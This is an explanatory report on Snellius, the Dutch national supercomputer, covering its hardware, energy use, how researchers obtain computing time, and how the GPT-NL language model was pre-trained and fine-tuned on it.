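# Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, and its use for AI research

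## What Snellius is and how its hardware grew

Snellius is the national supercomputer of the Netherlands, located in the Amsterdam Data Tower at the Amsterdam Science Park. Researchers across the country use it for calculations too large for their own machines, such as running climate models, simulating protein folding and training AI models. SURF runs Snellius. It is the cooperative through which Dutch education and research institutions share IT, and it had 121 members in 2024, including 14 universities, 36 universities of applied sciences and 7 university medical centres.

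Queen Máxima opened Snellius on 16 September 2021. It is named after Willebrord Snel van Royen, the Leiden mathematician behind Snell's law of refraction. The name also plays on *snel*, the Dutch word for fast. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands to build new national supercomputer*, Snellius is the seventh generation in a line that began in 1984.

Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflop/s. One petaflop/s is a quadrillion calculations per second, such as additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. In 2021 SURF planned for Snellius to reach 14 petaflop/s. By September 2024 its speed was 38 petaflop/s, according to a workshop talk by Nauta (2024, *SURF*). More than half of that speed comes from a single delivery of GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models.

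### How the parts work together

Snellius is a cluster, which Maastricht University's *SURF's Services* describes as a group of connected computers working as one system. Each computer, called a node, has its own processors, memory and disk space. Most nodes have only ordinary processors (CPUs). A CPU consists of cores, each of which can work through its own list of instructions, and the largest CPUs in Snellius have 96 cores. A GPU does many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so it runs much faster on GPUs. Each GPU node in Snellius has four GPUs and two CPUs.

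SURF groups similar nodes into partitions. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on eight GPUs. She logs in remotely and submits a short script that specifies a partition, two nodes and a time limit. Slurm, the software that manages the queue, holds the job until two nodes are free and then starts her program on both. The nodes read the training data from shared storage, and each GPU processes its own portion while exchanging results with the others. Traffic between nodes runs over InfiniBand, a fast network with very short delays. When the program finishes or the time runs out, Slurm releases the nodes for other jobs.

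Jobs can also be smaller than a node. Utrecht University's *HPC and Cloud Facilities at SURF* gives the minimum as 32 cores on a CPU node or one GPU on a GPU node. Other jobs are simulations that occupy many nodes for days, and for these the network matters as much as the processors. VU Amsterdam's *Research Support Handbook* (2026) lists the fast internal network as an important feature of Snellius because large models need constant communication between processors.

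### Cartesius and the 2021 contract

Snellius replaced Cartesius, a machine from the French manufacturer Bull whose oldest processors dated from 2013. Data Center Dynamics gives the speed of Cartesius as 1.3 petaflop/s, while The Next Platform gives 1.84. The lower figure probably covers only the two largest groups of processors, which add up to about 1.3 petaflop/s, and the higher one also includes several smaller groups and the 132 GPUs that SURF added in 2014. In 2020, Cartesius dropped out of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

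The new machine had a budget of €20 million. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science paid €18 million through NWO, the Dutch Research Council, and SURF paid the other €2 million, according to SURF's press release published by HPCwire (2021). At the end of 2020, SURF chose Lenovo over the incumbent supplier to build the machine, and it signed the contract on 1 February 2021.

Lenovo was to deliver Snellius in three phases, by July 2021, mid-2022 and mid-2023. One reason for the phases was that the AMD processors SURF wanted for the second were not yet on the market. Buying later also let SURF get more speed for its money, because chips improve quickly, and see what its users needed before choosing between more GPUs, more CPUs and more storage for the third phase. Computer Weekly reported that the finished machine would reach between 13.6 and 21.5 petaflop/s, depending on that choice.

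In 2021, the need for GPUs was far from obvious. The Next Platform expected Snellius to have few GPU nodes and pointed out that much academic software still ran only on CPUs.

### Four generations of nodes

The first nodes, from 2021, each have two 64-core AMD "Rome" processors. National Competence Center Netherlands' *Competence Map* lists 525 "thin" nodes of this type with 256 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and 72 "fat" nodes with 1 TiB (1,024 GiB). A few high-memory nodes have 4 or 8 TiB, for problems that are hard to split across several nodes.

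The first GPU nodes hold four NVIDIA A100s each, with 40 GB of memory per GPU. SURF began with 36 of these nodes and later expanded to 72, for a total of 288 GPUs. The expansion must have been in place by the 2022 TOP500 entry, because the speed listed there works out at about 21 teraflop/s (thousandths of a petaflop/s) per GPU for 288 GPUs, which is about what an A100 can do. The original 144 GPUs would each have had to run twice as fast.

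The 2023 phase added nodes with two 96-core AMD "Genoa" processors each. The 738 thin Genoa nodes have 384 GiB of memory each, and the 48 fat ones have 1.5 TiB. This phase arrived about a year later than planned. The Next Platform had expected it to use "Milan", an earlier AMD generation.

The third phase, for which SURF had chosen GPUs, was also about a year late. Nauta reported in September 2024 that it had "just arrived", with 88 nodes of four NVIDIA H100s each. That makes 352 GPUs, each with 94 GB of memory. Demand was rising fast by then, and NWO and SURF's *Reken er maar (niet meer) op* (2025) reports that use of Snellius almost doubled between 2022 and 2024.

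TOP500 lists the four groups as separate systems. "Peak" in the table is the theoretical maximum speed, and "Linpack" is the speed on a standard test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations.

| Part of Snellius | Year in TOP500 | Peak (petaflop/s) | Linpack (petaflop/s) | Linpack as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Rome CPUs | 2021 | 3.07 | 2.13 | 69% |
| NVIDIA A100 GPUs | 2022 | 6.01 | 3.60 | 60% |
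| AMD Genoa CPUs | 2023 | 5.71 | 5.40 | 95% |
| NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 2024 | 21.66 | 13.64 | 63% |

The H100 partition alone has a peak of 21.66 petaflop/s, well above the 14 that SURF once planned for the whole machine and just above the top of the range in the 2021 contract. The four peaks add up to about 36.5 petaflop/s, with GPUs supplying three quarters of it. This total is a little under Nauta's figure of 38, perhaps because the TOP500 entries leave out some nodes.

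Peak speed overstates how much the GPUs help many users, though. The GPU partitions reach only about 60% of their peak on Linpack, even though that test suits GPUs, while the Genoa nodes reach 95%. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a test that, like many scientific simulations, depends much more on how fast data moves in and out of memory. The H100 partition is two and a half times as fast as the Genoa partition on Linpack, but only about one and a half times as fast on HPCG, at 0.116 petaflop/s against 0.079. A researcher whose simulation behaves like HPCG therefore gains much less from the 2024 upgrade than the table suggests, and one whose software cannot use GPUs gains nothing directly.

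TOP500 includes the internal units of GPUs in its core counts. It lists 52,096 cores for the H100 partition, of which 5,632 are CPU cores and the rest are GPU units, 132 in each GPU. The Genoa partition's 150,912 cores are all CPU cores.

Snellius has also fallen down the list as faster machines have come into use elsewhere. Its H100 partition entered at number 94 in November 2024 and ranked 129 a year later. Over the same year, its Genoa partition fell from 197 to 262.

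### Who paid for the GPUs

The €20 million budget of 2021 was for a machine that included A100s. The contract also provided for a third phase that could consist of GPUs, so the original budget may have covered the H100s too. But the highest estimate in 2021 was 21.5 petaflop/s for the complete system, and SURF ended up with 38. Newer GPUs, which deliver far more speed for the same money, could explain the difference, as could extra funding. SURF's review of 2024 mentions the upgrade but gives no price or funder, and it is also unclear who paid for the second batch of A100 nodes.

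The question has some importance because GPT-NL, the Dutch-English language model, trained on Snellius in 2025 with 22 of the 88 H100 nodes reserved for it. If the project's own budget had paid for those nodes, the reservation would have taken little from other researchers. No public source from SURF shows whether it did.

Snellius had 352 H100s on 4 March 2026, the same number as in September 2024, according to *Infrastructure for AI*, a talk Aaij (2026) gave to staff at Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics. It is unclear whether SURF has added any GPUs since. Nikhef and SURF have a joint project for AI infrastructure, MERGE, in which Snellius will analyse more data from the particle physics laboratory CERN, according to Nikhef's *Scientific computing infrastructure gets big upgrade*, but it is uncertain whether the project will add hardware to Snellius itself. The only firm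 plan for an addition is a quantum computer that SURF will host and connect to Snellius. The European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC invited bids for it in 2025, with a budget of up to €9.95 million, half of it from a consortium that includes SURF (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

### Why memory and links matter for AI

For AI work, the step from the A100 to the H100 is larger than the table shows. The TOP500 measures speed with 64-bit numbers, which many simulations need for accuracy. AI training mostly needs only 16-bit numbers, which GPUs have special circuits to process. LRZ's *Compute*, a hardware overview from a German supercomputing centre, lists about 312 teraflop/s for an A100 at this precision and about 1,000 for an H100. Across all of Snellius, that comes to roughly 90 petaflop/s for the A100s and 350 for the H100s. These are theoretical maximums, and real training runs stay well below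 them.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A GPU can only calculate quickly with data in its own memory, and training needs much more room than the finished model does. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Two bytes hold the parameter itself and two hold its gradient, the direction in which training should nudge it. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that steady the process. A model with 7 billion parameters then needs

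7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB

before counting any intermediate results. That is too much for any single GPU in Snellius. It takes at least three A100s or two H100s. A whole A100 node has 160 GB of GPU memory, enough by this rule for about 10 billion parameters, and an H100 node has 376 GB, enough for about 23 billion. In practice the limits are lower, because the intermediate results take up space as well. There are techniques that save memory, but they usually cost time.

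When a model or its training data is split across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange data constantly. This is fast within a node, where the four GPUs sit on one board and are directly connected, but data moving between nodes has to cross the InfiniBand network. TOP500 lists a 200 gigabit per second version for the H100 partition, or 25 gigabytes per second on one link; the Rome nodes of 2021 have a version half as fast. The gradients of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB, so sending them once over a single link takes a little over half a second. If a training run does this at each of 100,000 steps, the transfers add up to more than 15 hours. Good software avoids part of this delay by sending some gradients while the GPUs are still calculating others, and several links can share the load, but a slow network would still leave expensive GPUs idle.

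How much the network matters depends on the kind of AI work. *Consequenties van beleidsopties voor een AI-fabriek* (Kemman, Vankan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the education ministry, distinguishes pre-training, which means building a model from scratch, from fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing one. Pre-training needs very large amounts of data and computing power, with heavy traffic between the parts of the model. Fine-tuning needs considerably less. Using a finished model needs even less, and Kemman and colleagues consider a supercomputer a relatively expensive way to do it. The network that makes Snellius a supercomputer is essential for a project like GPT-NL, but a researcher who fine-tunes a small model on one GPU hardly uses it.

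### Storage

Snellius has several layers of storage. Scratch space, the layer closest to the processors, provides temporary storage for files that a running job needs. Utrecht University lists about 6 TB of it for both the CPU and the GPU nodes. The next layer is a shared file system that all nodes can reach over the network. According to The Next Platform, the 2021 design had 12.4 petabytes of shared storage on a mix of flash memory and hard disks, only 1.6 times the capacity of Cartesius, although Snellius was several times as fast.

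SURF runs separate services outside Snellius for data that has to be kept after a project ends. Those listed by Maastricht University include a Data Archive for long-term storage and dCache, a disk and tape system with more than 50 petabytes.

### Cooling and power

SURF made energy efficiency a key requirement in 2021, and Lenovo responded with water cooling, which it calls Neptune. Water carries heat away far better than air, and Data Center Dynamics reported Lenovo's estimate that it would remove about 90% of the system's heat. This greatly reduces the need for fans, which also use power.

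The whole machine draws about 1.5 megawatts, according to *Hoe kunnen we AI-faciliteiten duurzaam exploiteren?* (2026), a talk by SURF's Axel Berg on running AI facilities sustainably. At that level, it would use about 13 gigawatt-hours a year. About 90% of the energy goes to computing and the rest to other components.

Of the two partitions with available power figures, the H100 partition is by far the more efficient. On the Linpack test it reached 13.64 petaflop/s at about 296 kilowatts, or 46 gigaflop/s (billion calculations per second) per watt. The Genoa partition reached 5.40 petaflop/s at 799 kilowatts, or less than 7 gigaflop/s per watt. Linpack favours GPUs, and the nearly sevenfold difference would be closer to fourfold on HPCG, assuming the same power draw. Both power figures come from the least strict of the ranking's measurement methods, which matters less for a difference this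 large than it would for a small one.

Running the chips a little slower saves more energy. TOP500 lists a second Linpack run of the H100 partition, tuned for efficiency, at 12.11 petaflop/s and 231 kilowatts. It was 11% slower than the first run and drew 22% less power, so the same calculation would take about 12% less energy. Berg describes the Energy Aware Runtime, software that makes this trade automatically. It monitors how a program behaves and lowers the clock frequency of the CPUs or GPUs where this slows the program only a little, without exceeding a maximum delay. For instance, a slower processor adds little to the running time of a program that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

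Berg also recommends cooling with warm water, which enters the servers at 36 to 40 °C and leaves at 45 to 55 °C. Outside air can cool water that hot almost all year without refrigeration. A data centre can then keep its total energy use below 1.15 times that of its computers. These figures are targets for AI facilities in general, not measurements from Snellius.

His figures on who uses the energy do come from Snellius. Fifteen accounts, 0.4% of all users, consume a quarter of the energy, and the top 10% of users consume three quarters. Most users need about as much as one run of a dishwasher, while the largest use as much in a year as a small sheet-metal factory.

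## How researchers get time on Snellius

Every job on Snellius draws on a budget of System Billing Units (SBUs), so researchers need a grant or a contract before they can run anything. Academic researchers rarely pay from their own project money. Their university or NWO usually pays, depending mostly on how much time they need.

### What an SBU buys

The number of SBU a job uses depends on the hardware it occupies and how long it runs. *Snellius Practical Guide* (Mekonnen and Seputis, 2026), written for a course at the University of Amsterdam, gives a rate of 128 SBU per hour for one A100 and 192 for one H100. The smallest share of a regular GPU node is one GPU with a quarter of the node's CPU cores, or 18 cores for an A100. Another partition offers slices of a GPU for small tests, at 64 SBU per hour. On CPU nodes, one core uses very roughly one SBU per hour.

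The cost of a GPU job is the number of GPUs times the hours times the hourly rate. Training a model for 24 hours on a full H100 node therefore costs

4 × 24 × 192 = 18,432 SBU

A researcher at VU Amsterdam gets 50,000 SBU by default. That is enough for two such runs, with 13,136 SBU left for about 17 hours of a third.

Mekonnen and Seputis tell their students to use H100s only if they really need them. This is sensible for tests and small models, which would leave much of the GPU idle. But a long training run may well use fewer SBUs on an H100. An H100 uses one and a half times as many SBUs per hour as an A100, but its theoretical speed at 16-bit precision is about three times as high, so each SBU provides roughly twice as many calculations.

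Slurm deducts budget for the time a job actually runs, according to IMAU (2025), Utrecht University's institute for marine and atmospheric research. Mekonnen and Seputis calculate a job's budget use from the hours requested, which gives the maximum. A job that finishes early uses less, but one that hangs keeps using budget until someone cancels it or it reaches its time limit.

### Grants and contracts

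SURF's *Access to compute services* compares small NWO grants, large NWO grants and direct contracts. The table lists university contracts separately from those that other organisations sign for themselves, and adds figures from VU Amsterdam, Utrecht University and Aaij's talk at Nikhef.

| Route | Who can apply | Size | Work involved | Time until access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University contract | Researchers and, at VU Amsterdam, master's students | At VU Amsterdam 50,000 SBU by default, up to about 1 million | A form; at Utrecht a 30-minute intake | About 2 days at Utrecht |
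| Small NWO grant | Researchers at listed knowledge institutions | Up to 1 million SBU | About an hour | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Large NWO grant | Researchers at listed knowledge institutions | Up to 30 million SBU | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 3 months, with some time available earlier |
| Own contract with SURF | Organisations, including non-members | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |

The university contract is the easiest way to start, but its terms differ by university. VU Amsterdam allows top-ups when the default allocation runs out, according to its *Costs and Getting Access*, but advises researchers to keep to smaller projects because the university's total is limited. Its researchers pay nothing directly, but the university bills their faculty. Utrecht University initially grants only 10,000 credits, or about 50 to 100 GPU hours, which it says is often enough to finish a project. The University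 of Amsterdam's science faculty hands out 50,000 to 100,000 SBU at a time, about three times a year, according to the user notes *Access Snellius GPUs*.

A small NWO grant is free, lasts up to a year and may be extended by six months. Its maximum of 1 million SBU equals about 5,200 hours on one H100, or 54 days on a node with four. Utrecht University describes it as non-competitive, meaning that applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. Aaij told colleagues that such requests are nearly always approved within a week.

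Large grants run for two years, with a possible third, and can include several hundred hours of help from SURF's specialists. Small grants come with four hours of helpdesk support or a limited amount of consultancy. The maximum grant, 30 million SBU, is about 156,000 H100 hours, enough to occupy all 352 H100s in Snellius for more than 18 days. Aaij puts the chance of approval above 95%, but only for applicants who have first used a small grant to show that their software works and runs well on more hardware. Approval takes about two months, and 10% of the computing time becomes available early on.

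These approval rates are one physicist's estimates for his own institute, not NWO statistics, and a group without Nikhef's experience in computing may do worse. SURF handled requests for 992 projects on Snellius in 2024, but its annual review does not give the number of rejections. A high approval rate is also little guide to how soon a job can run, because a grant is a set amount of computing time and everyone who has one joins the same queues.

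SURF's comparison describes the 2024 NWO call, which accepted applications throughout the year, according to Maastricht University's *NWO call for computing time on national computer facilities*. The main division, between small and large requests, seems to have stayed the same since. VU Amsterdam's guidance of February 2026 and Aaij's slides of March 2026 both put it at 1 million SBU.

### Companies and public bodies

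NWO's grants are for researchers at listed knowledge institutions. A company or government agency outside that group can sign a contract with SURF, which gives non-members a price on request. The price for members gives some idea of the cost. *Low-barrier access to cloud computing on ResearchCloud* (Treep and Ometto) reports that Utrecht University paid €33.14 per 1,000 credits. Based on Utrecht's estimate of what its credits buy, that is €3.30 to €6.60 per GPU hour.

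Small companies have also been able to try Snellius through EuroCC, a European programme that helps industry start using supercomputers. *EuroCC in the Netherlands* (Teijeiro Barjas, 2024) lists an offer of 50,000 core hours from SURF and up to eight hours of basic advice, with more for promising cases. NCC Netherlands (2024), the programme's Dutch centre, reports that 19 small and medium-sized companies received a total of 950,000 SBU and 304 hours of advice from January 2023 to September 2024. That is an average of 50,000 SBU each, or about 260 hours on one H100, which is enough to test an idea but not to train a large model. It is unclear whether companies can still get the same offer in 2026.

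Small firms with larger AI projects can apply to EuroHPC, which has a separate programme for giving them access to its European machines, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. Berg says the AI factory planned in Groningen will also target small firms, start-ups and government.

### From login to result

Suppose the VU researcher wants to use part of her budget for the 24-hour run on four H100s. She connects from her laptop to a login node over SSH, an encrypted connection. She shares this computer with many other users, and training a model on it would slow it down for everyone, so she uses it only for light work such as editing scripts, moving small files and submitting jobs.

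She first runs a ten-minute test on a slice of a GPU with a small part of her data. The test uses about 11 SBU and can reveal a typo or a missing file that would otherwise ruin the full run. Then she submits the full run, which Slurm lists as pending until a node is free. Once training starts, she can follow its progress in a log file from the login node. She can also log out, because the job doesn't depend on her connection.

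If the partition is full, the job stays pending. Slurm can show the reason and estimate a start time, but none of the user guides gives a typical waiting time. *Access Snellius GPUs* warns that long jobs and jobs that need a lot of hardware are harder to schedule. A job for eight nodes has to wait until eight are free at the same time, while a short job on one GPU can often fit into a gap. *Cluster Computing for Social Scientists with R*, by Verdicchio and Teijeiro Barjas, points out that users submit most jobs during office hours and Slurm keeps starting them at night.

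A group's earlier use can also affect its place in the queue. The PGC, an international psychiatric genetics consortium that keeps its data on Snellius, tells its members that they count as one group, so if one member runs many heavy jobs, the whole group's priority drops (PGC, 2023).

*Access Snellius GPUs* lists a time limit of five days per job on the A100 partition. A longer training run has to save its state regularly in files called checkpoints, so that a new job can continue from the latest checkpoint. A single job can still use up a small budget within the limit, since running a full A100 node for five days uses 61,440 SBU, more than the whole VU default.

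SURF can reserve nodes for a particular project, as it did with H100 nodes for GPT-NL. Slurm then keeps other users' jobs off those nodes, even when they are idle. The same listing shows five A100 nodes under reservation, without a reason. A reservation differs from exclusive use, in which a single job takes a whole node and nobody else can use the remaining cores or GPUs until it ends.

### Where the files go

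Each account has 200 GB of home space, which SURF backs up. This is plenty for code but not for large models. A full checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes up about 98 GB without gradients, so two would nearly fill the space.

Scratch space is much faster, and VU Amsterdam puts the limit at 8 TB per account. Mekonnen and Seputis warn that the system deletes files there after 14 days, and students have lost their final models this way. Researchers who need to keep large files on Snellius can request project space, which is about as fast as scratch and has no such deadline. SURF does not back up project space, so researchers need another copy elsewhere.

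### The ODISSEI Secure Supercomputer

Some data is too sensitive to analyse through an ordinary account. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) has microdata on individual people, companies and addresses. Researchers can link these records to study, for example, how a child's neighbourhood relates to later income. They normally do this through Remote Access, a secure CBS environment with limited computing power. For heavier work, they can use the ODISSEI Secure Supercomputer, a closed CBS environment that runs on Snellius hardware.

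ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure for the social sciences, developed it with CBS and SURF. They tested the idea on one research project in 2018, opened it for regular use in 2020 and moved it to Snellius in June 2022, according to ODISSEI.

A researcher can log in only through the CBS portal. From there she enters a work environment, prepares her script and submits a job. The system then sets up virtual compute nodes that use the same hardware, network and optimised software as other Snellius jobs. These nodes have no connection to the outside world, and the results go back to the CBS environment. The work environment runs on dedicated nodes, so it uses budget even while she is only editing a script.

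The system can handle very large analyses. Verdicchio and Teijeiro Barjas describe Kansenkaart, a project on differences in opportunity that ran about 150 million regressions on CBS data by splitting the work into hundreds of jobs across 50 nodes. ODISSEI also lists neural networks among the suitable uses and offers GPUs for them. But the closed network makes AI work more cumbersome, because a script cannot download a pretrained model or send data to a commercial AI service. Everything the script needs has to be inside the network before it starts.

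All researchers at SURF member organisations can apply, through their CBS project manager and SURF's helpdesk. They need permission to use the microdata as well as a computing budget, which can come from an NWO grant or a direct contract. CBS charges separately for its services, at cost.

Some sensitive data on Snellius is kept outside this environment. PGC works on the regular system and relies on a rule that bars members from taking its data off the cluster.

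### When researchers go to LUMI

Researchers whose projects are too large for Snellius can apply for time on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. LUMI reaches about 380 petaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark, about 15 times the combined speed of the four Snellius partitions. VU Amsterdam refers researchers with large GPU projects to LUMI.

SURF arranges the Dutch share of LUMI, and large requests go through NWO, as they do for Snellius. According to Holland High Tech's *Computing time requests possible on Europe's most powerful supercomputer LUMI*, applicants should first gain experience on the machine, which they can do with a small request through SURF. This is useful because software written for Snellius's NVIDIA GPUs may need changes before it runs well on LUMI's AMD GPUs. A large allocation on LUMI lasts one year, compared with two on Snellius.

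Researchers can also apply directly to EuroHPC. Its Regular Access call had cut-off dates in March and September 2026, and successful projects start within four months of the cut-off, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU's Regular Access call open for European researchers*. Few Dutch projects have moved to LUMI through SURF so far. In 2024 SURF handled requests for 25 projects on LUMI, about one for every 40 on Snellius.

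## Training GPT-NL and other AI models on Snellius

GPT-NL is a language model for Dutch and English. Its main tasks are summarising documents, rewriting them in simpler language and answering questions about a text the user supplies. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, has been building it since 2023 with SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). They train it from scratch because an existing model could contain personal data or copyrighted text that its makers had no permission to use. The Ministry of Economic Affairs has allocated €13.5 million to the project, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. The team has about 25 people, according to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026).

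*System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained GPT-NL on Snellius. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), ran from 16 June to 31 December 2025. It used 22 H100 nodes, or 88 GPUs, a quarter of the H100s in Snellius. Two passages give 220 and 202 nodes, but these must be mistakes, since the tables list 22 and Snellius has only 88 H100 nodes.

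### Preparing the text

Most of the preparation ran on CPU nodes. The team converted the files from each supplier to a single format, filtered out harmful and poor-quality text, and removed or anonymised the personal data of people who are not public figures. A companion report, *System Architecture Document Data Curation Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025), explains that the software cut each dataset into pieces so that Slurm could process hundreds of them at once. If one piece failed, only that piece had to run again.

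The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers made for many languages tend to split Dutch words into more pieces, so Dutch texts become longer and slower to process. Training the tokenizer on 120 GB of text took 64 hours on a single fat Genoa node. Converting the whole dataset then took a couple of hours, because the work could be split across many jobs.

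When training began, only 21 billion of the team's 363 billion tokens were Dutch. The team wanted Dutch to make up a quarter of the training data, so it repeated the Dutch text almost seven times in the first pass. During that pass, it received more Dutch text, including newspaper archives from the members of the trade association NDP Nieuwsmedia, which raised the Dutch total to 61 billion tokens. In the second and third passes, the team repeated the new Dutch text about 2.7 times. By then it had more code than it needed and used only about a third of it.

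| Billions of tokens | English | Dutch | Code | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 280 | 140 | 84 | 56 | 560 |
| Second pass | 269 | 117 | 81 | 54 | 520 |
| Third pass | 269 | 117 | 81 | 54 | 520 |
| Final phase | 266 | 73 | 32 | 8 | 379 |

The total is 1.98 trillion tokens, 23% of them Dutch. For the final phase, the team selected only sources it had rated as high quality, such as newspapers and municipal council records. It also gradually reduced the learning rate, which determines how much the model changes at each step. The team planned to raise the Dutch share to 35% in this phase, but according to the token counts, it was 19%, and English made up 70%.

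### Why 26 billion parameters

The team chose a size of 26 billion parameters because it thought a model with about 7 billion would be too weak for its main tasks, and one with 70 billion or more would need too much computing power. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text and the same nodes would have taken about 2.7 times as long, or roughly a year and a half.

The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of training computation, gave an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters. But the formula doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model needs less, and training it on more text can make up for much of the difference in size. At two bytes each, GPT-NL's 26 billion parameters take up 52 GB and fit on one H100, while a model with 70 billion parameters would need two.

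De Oliveira Filho and colleagues name both Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 as the basis for GPT-NL's design. Llama 3 is more likely, because they give reasons for choosing it and the training code was written for a similar design. Either way, GPT-NL uses only the earlier model's structure, not its trained parameters.

### Splitting the model across 88 GPUs

By the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, training GPT-NL takes about 417 GB of GPU memory, more than the 376 GB in an H100 node. Ordinary data parallelism, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, was therefore impossible. The team used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which also gives each GPU its own text but divides the model among the GPUs. Each GPU permanently stores 1/88 of the parameters, gradients and other training values, or just under 5 GB.

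GPT-NL has 48 layers, which process the text one after another. When the GPUs reach a layer, each one collects the missing parameters of that layer from the others, does the calculation for its own text and discards the parameters it collected. After the last layer, the GPUs work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, collecting each layer's parameters again. They add their gradients together, and each GPU updates only the 1/88 of the model that it stores.

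This saves memory but causes much more network traffic. PyTorch, the software the team used, handles some of that traffic during the calculations. The team saved more memory by discarding each layer's intermediate results and recalculating them when needed.

Each GPU read 12 pieces of text at a time, each 4,096 tokens long, and did this three times before the model was updated. One training step therefore covered

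88 × 12 × 3 × 4,096 ≈ 13 million tokens

Before the real run, the team tested models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on 20 nodes. FSDP processed more tokens per second than the alternatives at both sizes. The team then measured how speed grew from 1 to 22 nodes in three setups: nothing split, only the gradients and other training values split, and everything split. Training on 22 nodes was only slightly less than 22 times as fast as on one, which the team attributes to the fast connections between nodes. The team gives the network speed as 100 gigabits per second, half the figure in TOP500.

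The team started with the training code of OLMo, an open language model from the American research institute Ai2. Switching to a newer version, OLMo-core, made training about 20% faster in early tests.

### Keeping the run going

Jobs on the H100 partition could last five days at most, so 198 days of uninterrupted training would have taken 40 jobs in a row. In practice, maintenance and sharing the machine with others also interrupted training. When nodes broke down, training sometimes continued on fewer of them.

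The run saved a temporary checkpoint every 110 steps and a permanent one every 880. According to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), a pass through the data took about a month and a half, which works out to roughly a minute and a half per step. A crash would therefore have erased at most about three hours of training. The report also gives an interval of 220 steps in one place, which would double the possible loss.

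Because 110 is divisible by 22, 11, 10, 5 and 2, the team could resume training on any of those numbers of nodes without accidentally showing the model the same text twice.

Sixty seconds before a job's time ran out, Slurm sent it a warning so that it could shut down cleanly. A small file outside the job recorded the location of the checkpoints and the number of restarts. Using this file, a script could submit a new job that continued from the latest checkpoint. It could also do this after some kinds of failure, but others needed a person to intervene.

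The team also prevented some failures with checks before launch. A job started only if its code matched the approved version, because even one node with slightly different code had caused errors that were hard to reproduce. An optional test put every GPU under load and stopped the launch if one was faulty. The team still kept a "babysitting" rota throughout the summer to watch the run.

### How much computing and energy it took

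A standard estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. For GPT-NL this comes to

6 × 26 billion × 1.98 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations

At their full theoretical speed of 989 teraflop/s each, 88 H100s would need about 41 days for this. The run lasted 198 calendar days, including interruptions, so the GPUs averaged about a fifth of that speed. Based on a month and a half per pass, the average is closer to a quarter. Part of the gap comes from recalculating intermediate results, which adds about a third to the work and which the formula leaves out. The scaling tests could not show this kind of loss because they compared many nodes with one node, not with the theoretical maximum.

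The token count is also uncertain. The team lists 12,448 steps for the final phase, which would cover only about 160 billion tokens, not the 379 billion in the table. If the lower figure is correct, the whole estimate drops by about a tenth.

Pre-training took at most 418,000 GPU-hours, the total if all 88 GPUs were in use for the entire 198 days. At the normal rate of 192 SBU per GPU-hour, this maximum equals about 80 million SBU, nearly three times the largest grant available from NWO. A Dutch university group could not repeat the run through the ordinary application process, even if it had the data.

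GPT-NL's training run was still small by international standards. Apertus is an open language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Training its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took more than 6 million GPU-hours on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, at least 14 times as many as GPT-NL. The 352 H100s in Snellius would need almost two years to supply that many hours, even if they ran nothing else. GPT-NL also had a shortage of Dutch text, which more GPUs would not have solved.

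There is no published measurement of the energy GPT-NL used. The team tried to measure it with the Energy Aware Runtime, but the tool sometimes made Slurm unstable during long jobs, so they switched it off for some of the largest runs. The team planned to measure shorter runs, estimate the total from those and publish the results separately.

By a rough estimate, training used about 350 megawatt-hours, as much as all of Snellius uses in ten days. This assumes that the 22 nodes drew about 74 kilowatts for 198 days, which is a quarter of the H100 partition's power draw on the Linpack test. The real figure could be lower, because the nodes were not always busy and training may draw less power than Linpack. The estimate leaves out cooling, data preparation and fine-tuning.

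### Fine-tuning GPT-NL and OLMo

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. When the team asked GPT-NL what year *The Godfather* came out, it listed years from 1972 to 1992. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with good answers so that it learns to respond properly.

The team collected about 409,000 examples, including 15,000 in Dutch that human annotators wrote for the project. It excluded examples generated by other language models and those with unsuitable licences. Fewer than one in ten of the remaining examples were Dutch.

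Fine-tuning used 8 to 32 GPUs and took a few hours to a few days. GPT-NL's presentation lists a run of about 12 hours on 32 H100s. That is about 384 GPU-hours, or 74,000 SBU, less than a thousandth of the upper bound for pre-training. A small NWO grant would cover 13 such runs. For most research groups, fine-tuning is a much more realistic use of Snellius than building a model from scratch.

Because these runs took little compute, the team could try many variants. It used three methods to select the best examples, but every selection produced a worse model than using all of them. The team attributes this to having too few examples to throw any away.

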